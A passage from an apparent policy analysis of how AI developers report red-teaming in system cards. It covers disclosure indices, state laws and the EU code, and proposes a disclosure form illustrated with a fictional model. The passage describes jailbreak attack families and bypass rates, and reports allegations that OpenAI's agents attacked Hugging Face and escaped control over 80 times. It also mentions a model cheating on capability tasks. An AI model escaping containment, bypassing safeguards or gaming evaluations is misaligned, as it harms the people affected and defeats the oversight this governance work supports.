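But the page count doesn't show what the pages cover. Jailbreaks and prompt injection take up at most 6% of Anthropic's September card, and adversarial robustness takes up about 4% of Google's Gemini 4 Argon report. A developer could double the length of its card by adding coding benchmarks without telling readers anything more about attacks.

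The facts needed to interpret a red-teaming result also take up little space. xAI could have added them to its seven-page card for Grok 4 in perhaps half a page.

Counting the pages of only one document per model can also understate what a company has disclosed, because Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all publish some of their evidence outside the model's own card.

Length also makes reports harder to follow. For their newsletter, Free Systems, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. The cards contained roughly 476,000 words, which would take about 33 hours to read at 240 words a minute. The system cards averaged 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average. The article cites Zvi Mowshowitz's book-length reviews as a sign of how hard the cards themselves have become to follow.

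Campsie and colleagues found that the cards also serve different purposes. Some concentrate on capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety tests and the model's behaviour. The number of measurements ranges from a handful to dozens. Developers that use the same benchmark may run it with different tools or settings. Campsie and colleagues considered Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with extensive documentation of any kind, although xAI had published short cards since Grok 4.

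Free Systems' *Model Cards* condenses the reports on 28 models from nine developers into trading cards, which are meant to help readers spot gaps in the safety evidence. The card for GPT-6 Astra opens with a capability score of 99 and the length of OpenAI's report, 28,000 words. Readers can't tell from either figure whether the report includes results on jailbreaks. A short summary is a good idea, but to help readers spot gaps, its most prominent numbers should include an attack success rate and how much effort went into the attacks.

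### Do higher scores mean better testing?

FAR.AI's estimates of jailbreaking costs offer a rough check on the Future of Life Institute's grades. The institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same C+ for risk assessment. But FAR.AI estimated that jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol cost at least fifty times as much as jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Google model in the institute's grading sheets. The comparison isn't exact, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were newer than the Anthropic and OpenAI models that the institute reviewed.

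The grades match the attack results more closely for the lowest-graded companies. xAI got a D-, and its model was the cheapest of the four to jailbreak. DeepSeek got an F, and the safeguards on one of its models failed against almost every attempt in a separate test. This is too little evidence to establish a pattern, but it fits the idea that such grades can separate companies that take testing seriously from those that don't, without showing which of the serious companies has the stronger safeguards.

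Reviewers get most of their information from the companies they grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify the companies' claims and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests its safeguards thoroughly but publishes little may get the same low grade as one that never tests them.

Critics can also object that completeness scores reward paperwork, because a company can raise its score by describing its red-teaming more fully without improving it. Staufer and colleagues accept that thorough reporting takes time that evaluators often lack, and that readers may be unable to check a report's claims. They reply that other fields deal with false statements through formal scrutiny and occasionally the courts, and that explicit disclosure is a first step towards the same for AI.

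That reply seems right but incomplete. If a developer claims that experts attacked a model for 1,000 hours, those experts can contradict it, but nobody can contradict a claim of "extensive testing". A completeness score is therefore a useful measure of how much outsiders could check, but it is misleading when people treat it as a measure of what they would find.

To spare evaluators more paperwork, Reuel and colleagues let software fill in most of the record. They deliberately assign no grades, pass marks or completeness rankings. This removes most of the incentive to pad a report for a better rank, but also some of the pressure to improve, because the press is more likely to cover a D- than a list of empty fields.

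Scores can also penalise companies for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The index recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use. It makes no such recommendation to the eight companies that disclosed nothing on the subject, though some of them may do the same or worse. The advice is sound, but giving it only to the company that disclosed its practice gives others a reason not to answer the same question.

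Scoring the report and the conduct separately would avoid most of this problem. Staufer and colleagues score only the reporting, so an admission can only help a score. The institute's reviewers also sometimes reward candour, and credited Alibaba for disclosing its model's tendency to misbehave. But a reader who sees only an overall grade can't tell whether an admission raised or lowered it.

Finally, the scores go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, six days before Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5. In its July index, it therefore scored Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.7 and couldn't count the bug bounty in the new card. Reed and colleagues compared reports from spring 2025 with a standard that didn't exist when the companies wrote them. They warn that their findings may not represent current practice and recommend repeating the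 comparison for new models.

The institute repeats its index twice a year and kept 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous edition so that readers can follow each company over time. That makes its trends easier to trust than the fall in Stanford's average, but a stable list of indicators can fall behind the technology. None of these scores includes a proper measure of adaptive testing. If reviewers add one, they will also have to rescore some older reports so that readers can tell a change in the reports from a change in the scoring.

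## What do laws and codes require developers to publish?

Under California law, a large AI developer that releases a new frontier model without publishing a summary of its risk assessments can face a penalty of up to $1 million. But no US state explicitly requires developers to publish how many people attacked the model, how long they spent, or how many attempts they made. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers are expected to report much more detail about testing, but most of it goes to a regulator rather than the public.

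To compare the rules, suppose a system card contains everything else the law requires, but its whole account of safety testing is "Experts red-teamed the model and found no critical failure." Would the developer have complied?

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

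A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as this report, which must summarise four things:

- the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
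- other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework.

Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. There is no exception for "experimental" releases, the label Google used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Early access for selected customers also seems to count as deployment. If security teams use a model to find flaws in their own software, the report is probably due when they get access, even if the public gets access later.

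The one-sentence card fails the third item because it omits whether the experts were outsiders. The developer could probably fix this by writing "Our own experts".

Whether the rest is enough is unsettled, because the legislature didn't define "summary" and wrote that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practices. A developer could argue that the sentence identifies an assessment and gives its result. California's attorney general could reply that a summary of a catastrophic risk assessment has to mention which risks the experts looked for. The attorney general would have the better argument, but the developer could answer it by adding a few words about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The developer still wouldn't have to give the attack budget or explain how anyone judged success.

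What a developer must publish also depends on its own framework. If a developer has promised in its framework to report the hours its red-teamers worked, it has to report them, because the attorney general can seek a penalty if it breaks the framework. Developers that promise less have less to report, which gives them a reason to write vague frameworks.

Much red-teaming may fall outside the law. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A prompt injection that steals one person's emails falls far below these thresholds. For cyberattacks, the definition covers only what a model does "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a natural reading, this excludes attacks in which a criminal jailbreaks a model and directs it step by step, one of the main threats developers' cyber safeguards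 are meant to stop.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If the experts had found a critical failure, the sentence in the card would be false. It is harder to say whether the sentence would be misleading if the experts had worked for only an afternoon, or if the developer had defined "critical" so narrowly that almost nothing qualified. A court could reasonably find that readers would take "experts red-teamed the model" to mean a serious effort, but the law sets no minimum level of effort.

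### Redactions and omissions

A developer may redact its report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

These rules are sensible, but they apply only to redactions. A company that writes "four firms attacked the model for [redacted] hours" has to justify the gap, but if it writes only "four firms attacked the model", it has probably redacted nothing, because the law requires only a summary and a summary always leaves things out. It doesn't have to explain the omission or, under this rule, keep a record of the hours. A developer that wants to avoid questions about its attack budget is therefore better off not mentioning it.

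### Penalties and allegations in California

Violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million each, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause covers only large developers, although smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts such as the release date and intended uses.

An early allegation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

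OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it can also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

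OpenAI explained in its card why it thought the safeguards were unnecessary, which gave critics an argument to attack, although the Midas Project didn't accuse it of publishing an inadequate card. The one-sentence card would have given critics almost nothing to attack. SB 53 may therefore expose a candid developer to more allegations than a secretive one, though a detailed card also helps a developer show that it acted in good faith.

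Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. A July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly describes a draft with annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final law does not include them.

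*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the lighter approach. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against listing particular jailbreaks in a statute, since the list would be out of date within months, but a weaker one against requiring developers to report red-teaming hours and numbers of attempts, which they can count for any model.

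In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested experimental models and how closely it monitored them. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, possibly because SB 53 provides for financial penalties and the state also wants a court to order changes. The case could still show how California's courts treat a developer's reassuring statements about its testing, though its opening allegations concern the containment of OpenAI's own agents, not attacks on a released model's safeguards.

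### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

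The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text entirely. The rules on transparency reports, false statements and redactions now match California's almost word for word, so the one-sentence card would raise the same questions in New York. Penalties are higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

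New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they use third parties to test their safeguards, but the description goes in the framework, not in the report on each model. Readers could therefore learn how a company generally uses outside testers without learning what those testers did to the latest model.

The amendments also removed a duty that would have been very useful for checking red-teaming claims. The original New York State Senate bill would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing. Developers wouldn't have had to publish these records, but an investigator who doubted a claim of "no critical failure" could have checked it against them.

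New York could still ask developers to disclose more without passing another law. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could try to use this power to require developers to report attack budgets or grader error rates. A developer might object that the act's examples mostly concern safety incidents and frameworks, and that the power to "consider" requirements doesn't clearly include the power to impose them.

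In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same summaries as California's, but in a machine-readable format. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

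The auditor has a right to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. For the one-sentence card, the auditor could check who the experts were and what they found. The developer must then publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks compliance with the law, not the quality of the red-teaming, so it can approve a one-sentence summary if that is legally sufficient.

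### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can demonstrate compliance by other means.

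A company that follows the safety and security chapter must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is generally due by the time the company places the model on the EU market. It must cover testing in some depth.

- *Evaluations.* The company reports all results relevant to systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. It explains how the testers ran and scored each evaluation and how they drew out the model's abilities, and supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each.
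- *Safeguards.* It describes the safety measures it put in place and their limitations. Where its decision to release the model depends on a safeguard, it must test that safeguard under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking.
- *Outside evaluators.* It describes the access and resources they had, explains why it chose them, and provides any available reports they wrote, subject to confidentiality. If there were none, it has to justify that.

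The code also sets standards for the testing itself. Evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it could, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Companies must use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find any after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that these evaluators should get access to versions with the fewest safeguards, the kind of access that let SecureBio find the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra.

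The one-sentence card would clearly fail as a model report to the AI Office because it omits the scoring method, samples, safeguards and testers' access. A company that rejected the code would also need to provide more than that sentence, because the AI Act itself requires developers to describe any red-teaming in detail in technical documentation that the AI Office can request.

Companies must publish only a summary of the model report, though, and only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. Companies may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. A card that says "Experts red-teamed the model and found no critical failure" arguably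 already describes a result at a high level, so adding "We use classifiers to block dangerous requests" might be enough to make it an acceptable public summary.

The AI Office could read the code more strictly and insist that a more informative summary is "necessary", because independent researchers can't assess a risk from a sentence like that. But the code doesn't specify how much outsiders need to know.

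The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for a single violation. Models already on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

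### What officials see and the public doesn't

| Rules | Published | Available only to officials or auditors |
|---|---|---|
| California | Summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' involvement | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months; incident reports |
| New York, from 2027 | The same | The same |
| Illinois | The same in machine-readable form, plus redacted audit reports from 2028 | The same for officials; unredacted materials for auditors |
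| EU code | A high-level summary, where necessary | The full model report |

When a public system card gives little detail, whether regulators know more depends on the jurisdiction. In Europe, the AI Office may have read a detailed report. In California, officials don't automatically receive more information than the public about attacks on a released model's safeguards, because the confidential filings cover internal use and serious incidents.

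Most jailbreaks don't count as "critical safety incidents" under SB 53. Such an incident generally involves death, injury, the harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer. A developer that discovers a universal jailbreak after release wouldn't have to report it to the state under the incident-reporting rule if nobody had yet used it to cause serious harm.

California's attorney general can demand further information, but the OpenAI case suggests that getting it may be slow. In the complaint, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The office also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If these allegations are true, even a regulator with legal powers can struggle to learn what happened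 in a developer's tests.

The federal government has tested several models before release, so it may see more than any state. But the public doesn't know what standards it applies. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain the framework that the White House could use to review advanced models. If the government approved a model under this framework, outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone had checked the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

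### Proposals in Congress

Congress could replace the state reports with a federal one. In June 2026, two House members released a bipartisan draft bill that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also bar states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year.

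The bill's twice-yearly audits would be more frequent than those in Illinois, and they would start much sooner if the bill passed quickly. But its ban on state laws might end the reports that California already requires. States could argue that those reports concern a model's release, not its development, though SB 53 regulates both. Readers of system cards would benefit from the trade only if the federal disclosures and published audit findings contained more about testing than the state summaries do.

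Another House bill from June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). These reports would help officials decide which models need strong safeguards. Officials would also need red-teaming results to know whether the safeguards work.

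## What should a minimum disclosure contain?

Developers have no standard form for reporting red-teaming. The most detailed reporting template is for tests with fixed questions, and the broader guidance doesn't explain how to report repeated attempts. Together, though, the existing templates contain most of what a one-page form for adaptive tests would need.

### STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, whereas Reed and colleagues counted 23 when they compared three companies' reports. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for a more complete answer.

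| Group of criteria | What the report should contain | Use for adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The threat model, the scores that would show the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and a sample question with its answer | Carries over, though a sample attack may be too dangerous to print |
| Test construction and grading (9) | The number and format of questions, the origin of the answer key, who or what graded, and how well graders agreed | Mostly carries over, but lacks a rule for combining attempts on one target |
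| Elicitation (3) | The model version, the safeguards in use, any efforts to get round them, and the tools and computing allowed | Carries over, but lacks a stopping rule |
| Performance (3) | Average or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Carries over |
| Baseline (5) | Human experts' scores, or another comparison and the reason for using it | Needs a different comparison, such as the same attackers' record against older safeguards |
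| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a short-term forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements | Carries over |

McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM isn't sufficient for red-teaming and that some of its criteria may need adapting or may not apply. There doesn't seem to be a later version for other tests, since the STREAM page at GovAI, a research centre, still describes only the chemical and biological one.

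The elicitation criteria are the most useful for red-teaming. To get full credit, a developer must describe how hard its testers tried to bypass the safeguards, for example in hours. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a model answer in which an internal team spends 240 person-hours over six weeks and uses 47 jailbreak techniques, but it omits how many people took part and why they stopped.

Another of their model answers lists results that would raise a model's risk rating, including a "red team bypass rate" of at least 40%. It doesn't specify whether the 40% is a share of attempts, targets or techniques. The omission hardly matters in an example about benchmarks, but it would make a real red-teaming report very hard to interpret.

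STREAM gives credit only for information in the model report itself, not for information the developer has published elsewhere. This rule would suit red-teaming too. In its GPT-6 Sol and Luna addendum, OpenAI referred readers to an older model's card for the safeguards, and that reference would earn no credit under STREAM.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also started with benchmarks. Its draft covers automated benchmark tests, and it expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. Its parent agency, NIST, is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Neither draft is mainly about attacks on safeguards.

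### Audit Cards and the Canadian guidance

Staufer and colleagues focus on the circumstances of a test. They reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation and grouped the recommendations into six features that every report should describe.

- *Auditor identity.* The testers' expertise and track record, which the report can give in anonymous or combined form.
- *Scope.* What they tested and why, whether they will repeat the test, and what would make the result obsolete.
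- *Methodology.* How they ran the test and how to interpret the scores.
- *Access and resources.* Whether they could see inside the system or switch off its safeguards, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- *Integrity.* Who selected the testers and who paid them.
- *Review.* Whether anyone independent checked the work, and how readers can request corrections.

Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. They can put all this in a system card and don't need a separate document.

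The idea that a result can become obsolete is particularly useful for red-teaming. Staufer and colleagues suggest that this might happen after substantial retraining or a change to part of the system. By that standard, some of Anthropic's June results for Claude Fable 5 became obsolete within weeks, when the company added a classifier and redeployed the model. But for methodology, Staufer and colleagues refer evaluators to the literature on each type of test, so Audit Cards don't specify how to count attempts or check a grader.

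The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for developers, governments and outside testers, proposes that evaluators disclose at least five things: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. It builds on a guide to automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union.

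Some of the institute's advice fits adaptive testing well. It says evaluators should state whether a result describes a single try or a user who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways. If software did the grading, they should also report how far people checked it. The institute also explains what to withhold and from whom, which matters for the objections below.

Two other documents deal directly with attacks on safeguards. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. They then describe the safeguards, gather evidence from red-teaming and other tests, plan regular reassessments, and explain why the evidence is sufficient. The institute sees value in publishing that explanation, with redactions if necessary.

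OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more specific about effort. It recommends that reports on safeguards describe the attack strategy, the tools, and the "budget or effort allowed", subject to security and confidentiality. OpenAI published this advice in May, but just over three months later it published the GPT-6 Astra card without reporting how many hours the four outside firms had worked.

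### A short form for adaptive tests

The form below combines these templates. "New" marks items that the templates don't request in the same way. Some of the borrowed items come from advice on capability tests.

| Field | What the developer states | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who the attacker is, what they want, and what result would have stopped the release | McCaslin and colleagues; UK AISI |
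| System tested | Version, active safeguards, and differences from the released product | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Attackers' access and skill | What they could see, their tools and expertise, and their record against earlier safeguards | Staufer and colleagues; OpenAI; Kaur for the record |
| Attack families | Broad types of attack, and whether the attackers adapted | OpenAI. New: whether they adapted |
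| Budget and stopping rule | People, hours, attempts and computing cost, and why the test ended | McCaslin and colleagues; OpenAI. New: why it ended |
| Denominator | Number of targets, how the developer chose them, what counts as an attempt, and the rule for combining attempts | McCaslin and colleagues. New: the last two |
| Grader | Who or what judged success, by what definition, and the rates of missed successes and false alarms | McCaslin and colleagues; Canadian AI Safety Institute. New: the two separate rates |
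| Results | Successes and failures at several budgets, with uncertainty, and any claimed successes that the developer rejected | McCaslin and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Fixes and retests | What changed, who attacked it again, the effect on harmless requests, and the time left before release | UK AISI for reassessment; McCaslin and colleagues for the time left. New: the rest |
| Outside testers | Names, who chose and paid them, and whether they may publish without approval | Staufer and colleagues; Canadian AI Safety Institute. New: freedom to publish |
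| Material omissions | What the developer withheld or didn't test, why, who has seen it, and whether it affects the conclusion | McCaslin and colleagues; Charnock and colleagues for the last part |

STREAM has a criterion for how well an automated grader agrees with people, but a single agreement figure doesn't show which way the grader errs. A reader needs the grader's false positive and false negative rates to correct a reported success rate.

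Rejected successes belong in the results because the decision to reject them can change the conclusion. OpenAI gives the example of a capability test in which METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. After people reviewed the model's work and METR disqualified the successes that involved cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. In red-teaming, the developer has an interest in rejecting successes, so readers have even more reason to want the original count. Anthropic set a good example by describing the 11 "candidate breaks" it decided not to count.

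The form covers testers' freedom to publish because contracts can restrict it heavily. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work. Another makes an exception for non-commercial research on a version that is already public. An excerpt on confidentiality also covers the agreement's terms, so a tester may not be free to disclose them. The developer should therefore fill in this field. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the excerpts and for stating that payment never depends on a tester's findings.

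### A completed form

Suppose a fictional company, Example AI, releases a model called Heron 3. Its system card contains one sentence on safety testing: "Experts red-teamed the model and found no critical failure." The table shows that sentence beside a completed form.

| Field | In the sentence | In the form |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Nothing | A skilled criminal with an ordinary account wants working attack code. Example AI would have delayed the release if one technique had worked on 15 of 20 tasks, which it called a critical failure. |
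| System tested | "The model" | A near-final version with every safeguard on except account bans. The released version has one retrained classifier. |
| Access and skill | "Experts" | Eight professional red-teamers could see when a classifier had blocked them. The same team found a critical failure in Heron 2 after 35 hours. |
| Attack families | "Red-teamed" | Impersonation, tasks split into parts, and long conversations. The testers adapted their attacks. |
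| Budget and stopping rule | Nothing | 320 hours in total over two weeks. The team stopped at a limit it had agreed in advance. |
| Denominator | Nothing | 20 tasks, picked at random from a list of 60, with 40 conversations each. One success breaks a task. |
| Grader | Nothing | A language model flagged 18 conversations as successes, and experts confirmed 12. They also checked 200 of the other 782 at random and found two missed successes. |
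| Results | "No critical failure" | No critical failure. The team broke one task within 10 conversations and three within 40. |
| Fixes and retests | Nothing | Example AI retrained a classifier. The same team spent 40 hours on new attacks and broke one of the three tasks again. Blocked harmless requests rose from 2% to 3%. Six days remained before release. |
| Outside testers | Nothing | Example AI chose and paid Sample Security, which may publish its findings, but not working attacks, without approval. |
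| Material omissions | Nothing | Example AI withheld the successful attacks. A government institute read them and found that they don't affect the conclusion. Nobody tested stolen accounts. |

The completed form is about 250 words long. The original sentence was true, but it left out that the team had broken three tasks and that one of them broke again after the fix. It also left out how Example AI had defined a critical failure. Under that definition, a technique that worked on 14 of the 20 tasks wouldn't have counted, which some readers will find too lenient.

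The grader's record suggests that there were more successes than the experts confirmed. The experts found two successes that the grader had missed in a sample of 200 conversations, so it probably missed about eight among all 782. That would bring the total to about 20 successful conversations out of 800, though the sample is small and the true number could plausibly be between 14 and 40. Some of the undiscovered successes may have been on other tasks, so the count of three broken tasks is a minimum.

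The red team's results against Heron 2 help readers interpret the main finding. Against the same team, Heron 3 went more than nine times as long without a critical failure. But if both models were equally hard to break, and the team found critical failures at a constant average rate, a gap at least this large in Heron 3's favour would occur by chance about one time in ten. The safeguards have probably improved, but a second campaign would make the evidence much stronger.

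### Would the details help attackers?

Most of the Heron form would be of little use to a criminal, because knowing that eight people worked for 320 hours doesn't help anyone write a jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a type of safeguard that Anthropic uses, describes its human red-teaming in some detail without giving the attacks. Participants tried to find one technique that would work on all eight forbidden requests. An answer counted as a success if it got at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. Participants reported their own hours.

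The researchers also explain that they counted messages only from participants whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who weren't really red-teaming. That rule could also leave out an expert whom the classifiers hardly ever caught. Readers can raise this objection because the researchers published the rule, and publishing it gave attackers no useful help.

Other details are riskier to publish. If a card names the one attack family that worked, attackers know where to start. Results for each task could show them which safeguard is weakest. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to give the public a high-level description of the test but withhold anything about it that could help somebody misuse a model. A strict reading could justify withholding almost everything, since even learning that three tasks broke might encourage an attacker to keep trying.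 A better rule would be to withhold a detail if it would save an attacker substantial work.

The institute also distinguishes three audiences, which suggests a way to divide the evidence.

- *The public* gets the completed short form, with the attack families in general terms.
- *Regulators and vetted reviewers* also get the transcripts, the working attacks, and the results for each technique and task.
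- *The developer* gets everything it needs to fix the problem, including findings from testers it didn't hire.

Benchmark designers face the same problem. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, has separate sections on release controls, protecting attack details, and access for people who want to reproduce or audit the results.

Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for withholding sensitive details if it confirms in the report that an independent reviewer has received them and the reviewer provides a statement about them. For red-teaming, the reviewer should state whether the missing details leave the conclusion unchanged, weaken it, or make it impossible to judge. Readers would learn very little from a bare confirmation that the material was reviewed. The reviewer rather than the developer should write the statement, because the developer has an interest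 in calling a redaction unimportant.

This arrangement works only if somebody reads the fuller version. The AI Office can read it in Europe, but in California the developer would have to find a willing reviewer.

Some details become safer to publish with time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Software companies already have disclosure programmes for security flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that UK cybersecurity and AI security officials have suggested bug bounties could help AI developers in a similar way. On release day, a developer could disclose that testers had found a serious jailbreak, state how broadly it worked, and promise further details by a fixed date. Without a date, the developer could postpone publication indefinitely by never declaring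 the jailbreak fixed.

A jailbreak can remain dangerous after the developer fixes it, because it may still work on downloaded copies of an open-weight model or on a different model, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The objection therefore still applies to working attacks, which some developers may never be able to publish safely, but it is a poor reason to withhold the hours spent, the number of attempts or the grader's error rates.

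### Can anyone reproduce an adaptive test?

No disclosure form would let a second team repeat the first team's red-teaming. The model may answer the same message differently a second time, which would change the testers' later messages. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not allow full replication of benchmark results, since the model or the test may be private. Adaptive tests are even harder to replicate, because much of the method is knowledge the testers haven't written down.

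However, others can repeat parts of the work. A vetted reviewer can rescore the transcripts with a different grader. The developer can replay the successful attacks against a new version, although that is a static test. It can also give two teams the same budget and publish both results to show how much they depend on the team. If one team breaks three tasks and the other breaks 11, the first result alone would have been a poor guide to the safeguards.

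This objection is partly right. Readers can't fairly rank two companies' models from their completed forms, because the attackers, targets and graders will differ. In its playbook, OpenAI recommends fixed tasks, scoring and budgets for comparing systems, and the strongest credible attack for testing safeguards. These aims conflict, since the strongest attack on one model may be useless against another. Buyers who want to compare models will still need shared tests like Gray Swan's, alongside each developer's form.

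### How much work would it take?

McCaslin and colleagues tried not to require much more effort than a rigorous test already involves. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Much of the short form takes similarly little effort, because a developer already knows which version it tested, whom it paid and when the test stopped.

The new checks take more work. If each of Heron's 200 sampled conversations took five minutes to read, one expert would need about 17 hours, and two experts reading them all would need 33 hours between them. This would add up to a tenth of the time the attackers spent. A positive control could double the work of a campaign, unless the developer already has the same team's results from an earlier release.

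A developer should therefore be able to write "not done" in any field and give a reason. An answer such as "We did not check the grader because the test finished two days before release" would be embarrassing but useful to readers. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that outside testers fill in the parts they know best, which would save the developer time and probably make those parts more accurate.

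A small developer could reasonably object that even this is too much for a modest model. The Canadian institute recommends that disclosure be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact, so a company whose model can do little harm could complete only the fields on the system, budget and results. A company that already publishes a 200-page card has much less reason to object.

### Would developers optimise for the form?

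The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage gaming. A developer could manipulate any number that readers find impressive. It could add hours by hiring inexperienced testers, or add attempts by having software send thousands of nearly identical messages. It could also run five campaigns and complete the form only for the one that went best, or define a critical failure so narrowly that nobody would ever find one.

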